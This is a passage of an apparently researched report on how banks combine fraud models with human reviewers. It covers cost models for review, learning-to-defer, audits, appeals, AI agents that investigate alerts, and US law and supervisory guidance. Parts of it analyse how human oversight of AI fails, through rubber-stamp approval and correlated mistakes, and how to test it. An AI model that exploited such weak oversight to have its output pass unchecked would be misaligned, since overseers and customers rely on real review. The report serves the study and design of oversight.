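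In a queue made up mostly of false alarms, one effect would lead investigators to stop expecting fraud and release a thief's payment, while the other would lead them to think a fraud must be due and block an honest customer. Nobody has shown which is more common in banks. Experienced investigators know that most alerts are false, so long runs of false alarms should surprise them less than long runs surprised the volunteers. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that their cases may be skewed, which costs a bank almost nothing.

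Fatigue probably matters too, but these experiments barely test it. The galaxy sorters were as accurate at the end of their 150 pictures as at the beginning, but that is weak evidence of how accurate an investigator would be after five days on the same queue. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) cites an industry estimate that false alarms take up about 27% of financial crime teams' hours.

Time targets are likely to make the other problems worse. One of the fraud analysts said the experiment was much less stressful than real work because there were fewer payments to review in the time available. The analysts said managers often change the goal, for instance by asking for quicker reviews around Black Friday. An analyst with less than a minute per payment has time to read the screen but not to ring the customer.

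Reviewers may be blamed more for one kind of mistake than the other. A missed fraud leaves a loss on the investigator's record, while a wrongly blocked customer may just use another card. Suppose a manager hears of every missed fraud but only one wrongful block in twenty. A wrongful block that costs £20 then counts as only £1 to the investigator, and the probability of fraud that justifies blocking a £400 payment falls from 4.8% to about 0.25%. That investigator would confirm nearly every alert. A manager who counts only customer complaints would instead encourage investigators to approve more payments. This is an inference, because none of these experiments varied the blame. The analysts in the 2022 experiment, who risked no such blame, approved more than 70% of payments in every condition.

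### Green's case against relying on oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that requiring human review could do harm if reviewers are this unreliable. It examines 41 policies on human oversight, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. Most of the examples come from government, but Green notes that much of the analysis applies elsewhere.

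The argument is that people can't reliably do what human oversight policies ask of them. They follow bad advice and override good advice, and neither training nor explanations reliably correct this. Requiring human oversight therefore makes a faulty system look safe when it isn't. An organisation can answer any criticism by pointing to the person who makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, that person takes the blame instead of the managers who bought the system.

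Green concludes that if people don't trust an algorithm to decide without frequent correction, they should improve it or stop using it, not let it decide alone. He proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and get public approval.

The banking record partly supports this argument. Wells Fargo's system selected accounts "for employee review", yet the bank froze the accounts of more than a million customers. Having an employee in the process did not protect them, and it makes it harder to say who was responsible.

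The advice to fix or abandon a system that needs frequent correction is too strict for fraud detection. A model whose alerts are mostly false would be a terrible basis for freezing accounts automatically, but it is very useful for choosing which payments to investigate. Correcting it is the investigators' job, which the bank can staff and measure. Green's objection is much stronger when the system's output is in practice the decision and the reviewer has only a minute to find a reason to disagree.

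His own evidence includes an exception, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many errors made by a tool that scored reports of neglect and abuse. So it is useful for a bank to ask what its reviewers have that would let them do the same.

### When reviewers help

Reviewers are most likely to help when they have information that the model lacks. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the score didn't help analysts catch more fraud because the model and the analysts relied on the same signals. Calling the customer can add a lot, since the customer knows whether they made the purchase. The senior analysts who handled escalated payments could contact customers or research them online, but the experiment assumed, without testing, that they got every case right.

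*Managers versus Machines* (2022) studied bank managers who adjusted the risk ratings that a scorecard gave to business loans. The managers used their experience to make up for the scorecard's weak treatment of differences between industries, but they also made changes that seemed to reflect only personal judgement. Simple machine learning programs could reproduce the managers' ratings with more than 95% accuracy, so most of what the managers knew could have gone into a better scorecard. People are still needed for information that nobody has recorded yet, such as why a company has suddenly changed its supplier.

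Using such information takes time. A ten-minute check takes about as long as 15 forty-second ones, so a bank with a fixed number of investigators has to choose between reviewing many cases superficially and a few properly. It also has to decide which cases should get the longer check.

Reviewers also need the authority to overrule the system. Green points out that authority is not enough by itself, because judges who are free to ignore risk scores often do so in harmful ways, but the other conditions are useless without it. The professionals interviewed after the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. If the guidelines say that high scores mean fraud, such a reviewer will agree with the score whatever the customer says. A reviewer who finds twenty honest payments from the same shop in one morning also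 needs a way to get the rule changed so that later customers don't have the same trouble.

Feedback may be the easiest condition for banks to neglect. The fraud analysts said they normally learned which cases they had got wrong, but couldn't during the experiment. The bankers and recruiters in Italy and Germany complained that they had no such feedback. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

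Fraud teams get lopsided feedback even when the bank tries to provide it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) lists the unknown outcomes of declined purchases among the obstacles to combining people and AI. Investigators find out when they release a fraudulent payment but rarely when they block an honest customer, which could make them more and more cautious. A bank that investigates a random sample of blocked payments to measure its model can share the results with them. It can also slip old cases with known outcomes into the queue and tell each investigator afterwards how many they got right.

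### From the laboratory to a fraud team

Most of these percentages shouldn't be applied to a bank. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks and indirect measures. The radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, chosen to win their trust, and then 40 cases in which 12 of the suggestions were wrong. The galaxy sorters were online volunteers with almost no training.

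Experts doing their real jobs are sometimes influenced much less by a system's output. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American college. Admissions officers saw a score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. Applicants who got the more favourable score were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted, even when the models disagreed widely. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a medical trial in which researchers could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who had not.

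These results are evidence that people don't always copy the machine, but they don't show that experts catch its mistakes. An admissions officer who ignores the score avoids its errors but also gets no benefit when it is right. Both groups also had plenty of other information, such as essays or a patient in the room. Crime analysts in *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) likewise often checked the AI's suggestions with their own traditional methods. An investigator with only a score and a few lines of payment data is more like the laboratory participants.

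The two fraud experiments are the best guide, but they involved three people and an online retailer, with payments from 2019. Their findings on explanations are probably the safest to apply elsewhere, because the wider research also shows that confidence doesn't always match accuracy. Whether a score helps or hurts is much less certain, since the two experiments produced conflicting results.

A bank could test how seeing the score affects its own investigators by hiding it on a random half of their alerts and comparing the results. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in recall, it would need about 390 real frauds in each half. At a precision of 7.4%, that means roughly 5,300 alerts with the score and 5,300 without, or about two weeks' work for the 24 investigators in the example. The bank would then have to wait several months for the last fraud labels.

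## Which decisions should go to a person?

A decision should go to a person when a mistake could do serious harm, the software's confidence is low, and a reviewer can get relevant information the software lacks. Few card payments meet all these conditions, but a freeze on someone's only account often does. Review only helps if the bank has enough reviewers to examine cases in time, and if they sometimes disagree with the software's output.

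### The case for keeping people

Any model trained on past cases will flag some honest customers as suspected criminals. Suppose a family loses its home in a fire and spends the afternoon buying clothes, beds and a new phone in a town where it has never shopped. A thief with a stolen card might buy the same things. An investigator who rings the customer can understand the explanation at once and check it. Leitão and colleagues note that people can learn from very few examples and draw on experience that can't be turned into data for a model.

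A faulty automated rule can also repeat the same mistake on every matching account within hours, whereas an investigator who misjudges one kind of customer harms only the people in one queue. Bank of America's filter denied claims from more than 100,000 people. Reviewers can limit this damage only if someone compares their cases, because a single wrongful freeze looks like an isolated mistake.

The other two arguments are less about accuracy. Customers who can't access their wages have a reasonable claim to explain their situation to somebody who can act on it, however often the model is right about other people. Somebody at the bank should also have to answer for the decision. Green's objection applies here, since a reviewer with a minute per case makes a convenient scapegoat. The manager who sets the threshold and staffing levels is a better person to hold responsible.

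### The case for automating more

Human review is slow and expensive. The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026) reports estimates from 2023, quoted by the bank software company FIS, that US financial institutions spend $35 billion to $40 billion a year on anti-money-laundering work and that 90% to 95% of alerts are false. Two investigators may also reach different answers on identical cases, whereas a fixed model gives the same answer each time.

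Reviewers add mistakes of their own. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) simulated a security team whose software detected 98.4% of attacks and whose analysts recognised 90% of the real attacks they reviewed. Compared with minimal review, having analysts review every alert cut the false-alarm rate to about a twentieth, but it also cut detection from 97.1% to 88.5%. The loss follows directly from the analysts' assumed error rate, since 90% of 98.4% is about 88.5%. Any bank that lets reviewers release flagged payments will lose some detection in the same way. The loss matters more as models improve and reviewers have fewer mistakes to correct.

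Supporters of fuller automation can still keep people involved by having them set thresholds, test samples of decisions and hear appeals instead of approving individual cases. The two sides then disagree mainly about which mistakes can wait for an appeal. A customer whose card fails in a shop can usually pay another way, but one who loses access to their rent money may not be able to wait a week.

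### Review as a third option

The two-action rule assumed that the bank could only allow or block a payment. Review is a third option with costs of its own. Let *R* be the cost of the reviewer's time, *m* the share of frauds the reviewer misses, and *w* the share of legitimate cases the reviewer wrongly blocks. As before, *p* is the probability of fraud, *L* the loss from a missed fraud and *C* the cost of a wrongful block. The expected cost of sending a case to review is:

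*R* + *pmL* + (1 − *p*)*wC*

Suppose a missed fraud costs £400, a wrongful block costs £20, and a ten-minute review costs £5, at £30 an hour. Suppose also that the reviewer misses 20% of frauds and wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate payments.

| Probability of fraud | Allow | Review | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | **£4.00** | £6.79 | £19.80 |
| 5% | £20.00 | **£9.95** | £19.00 |
| 50% | £200.00 | £45.50 | **£10.00** |

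Human review is the cheapest option only when the chance of fraud is between about 1.9% and 14%. At 1%, the reviewer's time alone costs more than the expected loss from fraud. At 50%, the frauds a reviewer missed would cost the bank £40 on average per transaction reviewed. That is more than it costs to block an honest customer, so blocking without review is cheaper.

If wrongly freezing someone's only account costs £500, review becomes the cheapest option for any fraud probability between about 9% and 85%. At 50%, for example, the expected cost is £250 for freezing, £200 for allowing and £57.50 for review.

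This depends on the reviewer being willing to disagree with the system. Suppose a different reviewer confirms almost every alert, missing only 2% of frauds but wrongly freezing 90% of honest customers. Review at 50% then costs £234, which is more than doing nothing. The bank could truthfully say that a person had approved every freeze, but it would get very little benefit from the £5 it paid for each review.

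The formula also gives the most a bank should pay for a review. Review is most useful where allowing and blocking cost the same, which happens when *p* = *C* / (*C* + *L*). Each then costs *CL* / (*C* + *L*), and a review costs *R* plus (*m* + *w*) times that amount. Review is therefore worth buying at some probability only if:

*R* < (1 − *m* − *w*) × *CL* / (*C* + *L*)

For the careful reviewer, the limit is about £14 for a card payment and £167 for a freeze. The professional analysts in the 2022 retail experiment caught 49% of frauds and wrongly declined 12% of honest payments when they saw the score. At those rates, the limits would fall to about £7 for a card payment and £82 for a freeze. Mediocre reviewers are therefore barely worth using for card payments but can still be valuable for freezes.

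A bank with too few reviewers should send them the cases in which they save the most money. With these figures, reviewing a £400 card payment saves at most about £9, while reviewing a freeze at a 50% probability of fraud saves £142.50. The model is simple. It leaves out what an honest customer loses by waiting for the reviewer, and it assumes that reviewers make mistakes at the same rate whatever the probability of fraud.

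### Learning to defer

A bank can choose cases for review by sending people the ones the model is least sure about. But people may find those cases just as hard. Learning to defer also takes account of how likely the person is to be right. In its basic form, the system passes on a case when:

P(the person is right about this case) ≥ P(the model is right about this case)

Suppose the model is 60% sure about one payment and 80% sure about another. Reviewers are right about 55% of cases like the first and 95% of cases like the second, because a phone call settles the second kind. A system that used only the model's confidence would send reviewers the first payment, whereas one that had learned to defer would send them the second.

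To estimate how likely reviewers are to be right, the system needs past cases with both the true outcome and the person's decision. Leitão and colleagues explain that banks rarely have enough of these cases. The standard methods need a human decision for every training case, but fraud analysts might see only 5% of purchases, and those are the difficult ones. To compare analysts fairly, several would have to judge the same cases. If all ten members of a team reviewed every case, the team would get through a tenth as many.

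The basic rule also doesn't account for analysts' limited capacity. If one analyst is better than all the others at everything, the rule sends that analyst every case. Some methods also let the model specialise in the cases it keeps, at the expense of those it passes on. If half the analysts are then off sick, the bank has to rely on a model that never properly learned to judge the cases they would have handled.

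Analysts also differ in ways that are hard for a system to learn. Raman and Yee (2021), in *Improving Learning-to-Defer Algorithms Through Fine-Tuning*, tried to tailor a system to individuals who sorted pictures. This made the system better at predicting the mistakes of simulated people with simple strengths and weaknesses, but it didn't work consistently with 11 real people.

A person's accuracy can change within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who cleared 83% of healthy mammograms in the early morning but only 72% in the late morning. The paper's own system tracks whether a person's recent decisions were right and sends them fewer cases when their accuracy drops. It beat standard methods in all three main tests, but the people in those tests were simulated. A bank would struggle to copy it because confirming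 whether a case was fraud can take months, which is too late to detect that an investigator is tired on a given afternoon.

### Simulated analysts

Researchers simulate people's decisions because records of real ones are scarce. In 2023, Alves and colleagues found only two public collections of real decisions suitable for studying a team of several experts, and neither involved fraud. One had 4,374 chest X-rays and the other had 1,471 tweets.

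The FiFAR dataset adds the decisions of 50 synthetic analysts to the applications in the Bank Account Fraud dataset. To generate each decision, a program starts with the correct answer and flips it with a probability that depends on the details of the application and, for many analysts, the model's score. Some analysts rely heavily on the score, some look at only a few details, and some are especially likely to reject honest older applicants. Each analyst can review only a limited number of cases, and half the team is absent in some of the 300 test scenarios.

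The researchers compared a simple way of assigning cases with two learned ones. In the simple method, software rejected the highest-scoring 5% of applications, gave the next highest to analysts at random until the analysts had no time left, and accepted the rest. The learned methods predicted each analyst's mistakes and matched analysts to cases.

With a mixed team of analysts, the simple method had the lowest losses under every set of conditions. Its losses were equivalent to 746 to 768 missed frauds, compared with 765 to 790 for the learned methods and 918 for the model alone. The researchers suspect that the learned methods were trained on too few decisions about real frauds to predict mistakes well. One learned method beat the simple method when all the analysts were of a single, more predictable type.

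*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presented a later method that did better. It needed only one analyst's decision per past case and planned the assignments for a whole batch at once. In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, it reduced mistakes, weighted by severity, by 8.4% on average. It was the best method in five of six scenarios, and the sixth was inconclusive. In one central scenario, the model alone made mistakes equivalent to 4.6 missed frauds per 100 alerts, compared with 4.0 for random assignment to the team and 3.4 for the new method.

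These gains may not carry over to real teams. The researchers designed every simulated analyst to do better, on average, than rejecting all the flagged applications, so they partly assumed that people were worth consulting. Real data remain so scarce that *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) used three algorithms as the "experts" in its test on fraud data. A bank without good records of its analysts' decisions can reasonably start with the simple method while it collects those records.

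### Holds and the people behind them

Holding one payment gives a reviewer time to act and disrupts an honest customer much less than freezing the whole account. It only works if someone looks at the payment before the hold runs out.

*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates this problem for Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, where banks can't reverse a completed payment. A Brazilian bank may hold a suspicious outgoing payment for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. In the simulation, the payment goes through when the hold ends unless an analyst has refused it.

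The timing of the analysts' shifts had a large effect on how many alerts they reviewed in time. One rule blocked the highest-scoring payments and sent the next highest to six analysts. When the analysts' hours followed the daily pattern of payments, 2% of the alerts expired before anyone reviewed them. When the bank spread the same number of hours evenly over day and night, 52% expired. With half the team, 77% expired.

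Another rule sent analysts fewer alerts as their queue grew. With six analysts, victims lost 22% of their money under this rule, compared with 12% under the fixed rule. With three analysts, losses under the two rules were about the same, at 31% and 32%. These percentages are probably too low, because in the simulation criminals' accounts are easier to spot than real ones and every bank applies the same rule. The comparison between shift patterns seems more reliable, and changing a rota costs a bank little.

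When reviewers fall behind, what happens to a payment or account by default determines who is harmed. A staff shortage helps thieves if held payments go through without review, but it harms honest customers if freezes last until somebody lifts them, as happened to Californians whose benefit cards stopped working. A bank could make every freeze expire after a day or two unless a named person renews it. Brazil has a similar limit, allowing the receiving bank to block a suspicious incoming payment for up to 72 hours.

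### Asking the customer first

Asking the customer an automatic question is often the cheapest way to learn something that isn't in the payment data. Suppose a question in the app costs 20p, stops 90% of thieves and makes 2% of honest customers give up. At a fraud probability of 5%, its expected cost is £2.58, compared with £9.95 for a review. If these guesses are roughly right, the bank should ask the customer before it involves an investigator.

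In an authorised-payment scam, a call from an investigator is more useful than an automated message, because the victim will confirm the payment if a message asks them to. The investigator can ask how the customer met the payee, whether anyone told them what to say to the bank, and whether they have managed to withdraw any money from the investment. The bank should therefore consider the type of fraud it suspects, as well as the risk score, when choosing between a message and a call.

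### Auditing the cases nobody flagged

To look for frauds that never raised an alert, a bank can investigate a random sample of the payments its system would have approved.

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) uses such audits to decide how much a bank may automate. The bank sets a limit, for example that no more than 2% of automatically approved payments may be fraudulent. It then calculates a cautious upper estimate of the fraud rate from the audits and adds an allowance for how much fraud may have changed since. The software may approve a group of payments only if this sum is below the limit, and people review the rest.

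In a test on online payments, 6,643 audits had found 85 frauds, or 1.3%, by the start of one day. A cautious estimate put the fraud rate at 1.9%, just under the limit, so the software approved 2,777 of that day's 3,267 payments. Analysts reviewed the other 490 and audited 308 of the approved ones. Later, 1.5% of the approved payments turned out to be fraudulent.

Audits use staff time that automation is meant to save. When the bank in this test audited 5% of payments, people reviewed 27% of all payments, because there was too little evidence to automate more. Auditing 10% lowered the share people reviewed to 23%, but auditing 30% raised it to 38%.

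Audit evidence becomes much less useful as it ages. When Deng assumed that fraud rates didn't change, the software could handle 84% of payments. Allowing for a possible rise of 0.05 percentage points a day cut that share to 5%, because the audits were about two weeks old on average and the allowance used up over a third of the limit.

In both of Deng's payment datasets, the audits sometimes justified automatic approval but never automatic blocking. The strict limit for blocking allowed at most 5% of blocked payments to be honest. Under the cost rule above, by contrast, a bank would block card payments that were 80% likely to be honest. A bank that wants to block payments automatically has to decide openly which of these standards it accepts.

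Random audits are much less efficient when fraud is rare. About 3.7% of the payments in Deng's main test were fraudulent. In the earlier example of a million payments, the system missed 100 frauds among the roughly 995,000 payments it didn't flag, so an investigator would have to check nearly 10,000 of them, on average, to find one. The bank would find more fraud by auditing payments that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 60 of the missed frauds are among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged payments. A random sample of 1,000 of those would contain about six frauds, and the bank could multiply by ten to estimate the total for that group. It would still need a smaller sample from the rest, in case a new kind of fraud gets very low scores.

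### Testing the reviewers

Planted cases with known outcomes test reviewers well only if the cases are as hard as the real work. Mou and colleagues examined records of people who had labelled ordinary pictures, and found nine who passed all the official attention checks even though their accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of the session. Investigators can catch an obvious planted fraud without reading carefully, so a bank needs to plant difficult ones late in the shift to find out whether they still are.

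If the best investigator gets the hardest cases, they may appear to be the worst. In their 2024 paper, Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving every investigator randomly chosen cases, which makes comparisons fair and provides better data for assigning work.

Another safeguard is a second reviewer who sees the evidence but not the model's score. FiFAR offers some indirect support for this. Its score-following analysts had similar recall and false-positive rates to its standard analysts, but under the simple assignment method, losses were about 815 with the score-following team and about 740 with the standard team. This was because the score-following analysts tended to repeat the model's mistakes. The researchers built this tendency in, so the result illustrates the danger but doesn't show how common it is among real investigators.

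A second reviewer can help a lot when the first is too compliant. Suppose the reviewer who wrongly freezes 90% of honest customers passes each proposed freeze to the careful reviewer from the earlier example, who doesn't know the score or the first decision. If their mistakes are independent, the expected cost at a fraud probability of 50% falls from £234 to about £64. But if the first reviewer is already careful, requiring a second to agree to each freeze raises the cost from £57.50 to about £80, because more frauds get through. A bank should therefore measure how often its reviewers disagree with the system before it pays for another layer of review.

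Hiding the score may not make the two reviewers' mistakes independent, since both might still see the same few lines of payment data. The second reviewer adds more if also given the customer's explanation.

### Appeals

Fast appeals reduce the need for review in advance. If a customer can reverse a wrongful freeze within hours, the freeze might cost £100 instead of £500. At a fraud probability of 50%, freezing immediately would cost £50 on average and reviewing first £47.50, so it would hardly matter which the bank did first. This leaves out the cost of staffing the appeals. It also assumes that every wronged customer can appeal, which may not be true of someone who is ill, speaks little English or has just lost access to a phone.

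The person who hears the appeal has to be able to lift the freeze. An employee who can only explain the decision or send the customer to another organisation doesn't reduce the harm the freeze causes. The bank also needs to record the outcomes of appeals, because successful appeals are among the few ways to learn which blocked customers were honest.

Banks designing an appeals process have little research to draw on. Gabani's survey of work on LLMs in fraud detection and content moderation, *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026), found appeals among the least developed topics. Brazil will provide a useful test of appeals. Zeimarani and colleagues report that people there whom a bank has marked as suspected fraudsters have been able to contest the marking since September 2026, and must get a decision within seven days. The marking would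 otherwise last five years, though a week is still a long time for someone who can't make payments.

### AI agents that investigate alerts

Some banks now give part of the investigation to AI agents, which gather records, compare them and write a conclusion. The banks differ in how much they let the agents decide.

Starling's agent goes furthest in automating decisions. It investigates alerts from the bank's transaction monitoring, documents the evidence and reaches a decision within 17 seconds, according to The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts* (2026). The bank hasn't said how much of this work people review, and it hasn't published the agent's error rates.

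FIS built its agent only to make recommendations. An analyst has to confirm each case before the bank closes it, and each statement in the agent's report links to the record it came from. Amalgamated Bank, which helped design the agent, projects that it will cut the time for a first review by more than 90%. At that rate, a ten-minute review would take less than a minute, which may be too short for a real check.

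Other reported gains are smaller. First National Bank of Omaha says its agents have halved the time people spend on each case and made their responses more consistent, according to American Banker's *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*. The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%* cites a claim by the consultancy McKinsey that banks have cut human processing time by more than 40% and produced reports that were more complete than the analysts' own. Completeness was measured against a checklist, and a complete report can still reach the wrong conclusion. McKinsey also says that 30% to 50% of the agents in a network may have to work on quality checks and traceability.

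Public evidence on accuracy is thin. None of the 18 fraud studies in Gabani's survey, which covers work up to May 2026, clearly reported the time or dollar cost per decision, or whether the model's confidence matched how often it was right. Most of the evidence on investigative agents came from three systems. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), an LLM working alone ranked money-laundering alerts worse than older machine learning models did. It scored 0.52 on a measure of precision across all levels of recall, where 1 is perfect, while a graph network scored 0.69. A system that retrieved evidence for the LLM and checked its reasoning scored 0.75.

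An agent is a useful second opinion only if it makes different mistakes from the detector, which is doubtful when both use the same data. Starling presents its agent's direct access to the bank's own live data, behaviour patterns and transaction history as an advantage, but a fraud model uses much the same information. Similarly, Alves and colleagues avoided using trained models as their synthetic analysts because models that share most of their inputs may agree too often.

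Honest payments that raise alerts resemble fraud in the bank's data, so an agent reading the same data may wrongly suspect them more often than other honest payments. Suppose it wrongly suspects 5% of ordinary honest payments. At that rate, it would uphold about 250 of the 4,998 false alarms in the earlier example, but it might uphold half of them, or about 2,500. To measure how often the agent is wrong, the bank could have people contact the customers in a random sample of its cases, both closed and upheld. The agent would not review the 100 frauds that the detector missed, because they raised no alerts.

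A bank can also design the agent to be more independent. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes such a design for computer-security alerts. One agent plans the investigation and proposes a conclusion, citing the evidence for it. Ordinary software without an LLM fetches the records. A second agent challenges the conclusion using only the evidence, and a third decides between the two. In a bank, the second agent could work without access to the fraud score. If all three agents use the same LLM, though, they may miss the same things.

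Agents may be most valuable on payments that nobody investigates today. If an agent were as accurate as the careful reviewer but cost 10p a case instead of £5, then under the cost model a £400 payment would be worth investigating at a fraud probability as low as 0.34%, compared with 1.9% for a person. A bank could use agents to release or hold card payments, and keep its investigators for account freezes and for customers who dispute the result. The bank would first have to measure the agents' error rates on its own alerts.

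## What do law and bank supervisors require?

The law mostly regulates outcomes, and it rarely requires a bank to have a person check its software's work before it reaches customers. A bank has to investigate a reported theft, treat customers fairly and state its fees correctly, whether an employee or a program does the work. Supervisors published a lot of advice on AI in 2026, but much of it isn't binding, and it doesn't seem to cover some harmful kinds of software.

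### The American duty to investigate

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E require a bank to investigate when a customer reports an error. *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*, published in the Federal Reserve's Consumer Compliance Outlook, explains that a valid notice must arrive within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that first shows the error. The notice must also identify the customer and the account, and explain why the customer believes there is an error. The customer can give notice by phone or in writing. The bank must then start investigating promptly, although it may ask for written confirmation within ten business days (Consumer Compliance Outlook, 2025).

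The bank normally has ten business days to reach a decision. It can take up to 45 days if it first credits the disputed amount to the customer's account, and longer for some payments, such as debit card purchases in shops. If a customer reports an unauthorised $400 withdrawal on Monday 1 June 2026, the bank has until 15 June to decide or to credit the $400. If it credits the money, it has until 16 July to finish. The bank must correct an error within one business day of finding it, according to the text of the Act in LegalFix's *§ 1693f. Error resolution*. If it finds no error, it must explain why in writing and, on request, give the customer the documents it relied on. If the case goes to court, the bank has to prove that the customer authorised the transfer.

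These rules do not require the investigator to be human. A program might investigate some claims quite well by comparing the place of a withdrawal with the customer's home and earlier habits. Bank of America's fraud filter instead denied every cash-machine claim without investigating, so in effect customers had to prove that their claims were true.

A chatbot may have to decide whether a customer's message legally counts as reporting an error, without anyone noticing. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors* explains that a customer who only asks whether a payment went through hasn't reported an error. So "Did my gym payment go out?" doesn't start an investigation, but "I never agreed to that gym payment" does. "I don't recognise this payment" could be a question or a report. A bank can avoid the problem by having its chatbot ask what the customer means, or by treating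 every doubtful message as a report of an error.

Regulation E protects only consumers, and it usually doesn't cover a scam victim who sent the money personally, because the victim authorised the transfer. For business payments, state commercial law generally lets a bank leave the loss with the business if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. A company that loses its payroll money to an impostor may therefore have a much weaker claim than an employee has when a thief copies their debit card.

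### When a practice is unfair

American law also bans unfair practices in consumer finance. Under the U.S. Code (2024), a practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that injury.

A wrongful account freeze easily meets the first part of the test if it leaves someone without wages for two weeks. It probably meets the second, since even careful customers can't prevent a false alarm. The third part is harder to meet, because freezes also stop thieves. But if a hold on one suspicious cheque would stop the same fraud, freezing all of a customer's accounts causes more injury for little extra benefit.

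The cost rule that a bank uses to set its threshold might count only the bank's own losses and leave out the injury to an honest customer who can't pay rent. This legal test includes that injury, so a profitable threshold can still be unlawful.

The CFPB can enforce such a ban, and the banking agencies can enforce a substantially similar one under the older Federal Trade Commission Act, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's examination procedures (FDIC, 2024). Their authority matters more now that the CFPB has cut back its work.

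### The April 2026 guidance on model risk

Bank supervisors also examine how banks manage model risk, the potential for loss or bad decisions from using a model's output. On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced their main guidance on the subject, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve issued the new text as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2. In its version, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew a handbook for examiners and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

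Much of the advice suits fraud classifiers. The agencies describe sound practice as testing a model before first use, comparing its output with what happened, and continuing to monitor it. They also recommend "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who understand the model, are independent of it and have enough influence to get it changed. If a bank urgently needs a model before testing is finished, it should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

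However, the agencies say that the guidance isn't enforceable and that they won't criticise a bank for not complying with it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The scope is also narrow. The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. They exclude fixed rules not based on such theories, as well as generative AI and AI agents, which they call "novel and rapidly evolving".

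A boosted-tree fraud model is therefore covered, but a chatbot built on an LLM is not. A filter made of three yes-or-no flags also seems to fall outside the guidance, since it estimates nothing. It could arguably be covered if the flags came from a statistical study of past fraud, but it would be odd for their origin to matter, because customers lose the same money either way. The agencies expect banks to handle whatever the guidance leaves out through their general risk management.

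The definition of model risk has also changed, from "adverse consequences" in the 2011 guidance to adverse *financial* consequences in the new guidance. When a bank wrongly freezes an account, the customer bears most of the harm. A bank that reads the new definition as covering only its own losses could rank a model that freezes accounts as low-risk.

The agencies seem to know that the gap for generative AI needs attention. In April, they said they planned to ask banks and the public for information about AI and model risk "in the near future". Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called for an assessment of whether the existing guidance is "fit for the future". According to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*, she expected other risk-management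 practices to cover generative AI and agents for now. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that this leaves bankers to work out for themselves how to handle agents.

### The November 2026 framework

The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is now the US government's name for what it used to call artificial intelligence. The accompanying framework helps examiners assess how national banks use AI, and applies mainly to generative AI and agents.

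The OCC (2026) links the strength of a bank's controls in its AI examiner framework to the harm a system could do, not to how advanced it is. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps employees draft text. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) describes the OCC's four risk tiers, which are illustrations, not fixed categories.

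| Tier | Typical system | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: critical | Acts with some autonomy; high impact; hard to reverse | Payment agents, instant credit decisions, releasing fraud holds |
| 2: high | Acts while a person monitors it, or strongly influences a decision | Messages from agents to customers, decisions on money-laundering alerts |
| 3: moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve | Summaries for credit staff, research |
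| 4: low | Takes no direct action and sees no customer data | General productivity tools for staff |

The tier given to fraud holds makes sense because a bank that releases a thief's payment may never get it back. The examples don't include placing a freeze. A freeze is easier to reverse, which would lower its tier, but it can severely affect the customer. An examiner who considers only whether the bank can undo a freeze could overlook the harm to a family whose rent is due that week.

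The OCC also warns against reducing the human role to "a nominal click", in a passage quoted by Crowell & Moring. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, a reviewer may need the expertise, information, time and authority to reject an action or stop the system. A large volume of approvals can make review ineffective. This fits evidence that reviewers often miss mistakes when they have little time or information.

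A bank can use records of approvals and refusals to support its claim that human review works, but those records can be ambiguous. If reviewers approved 9,990 of 10,000 proposed account freezes, the software may have been excellent, or the reviewers may have been approving them without reading the cases. An examiner can't tell which without knowing how many of those customers were honest, so the bank would also have to investigate a sample of the freezes.

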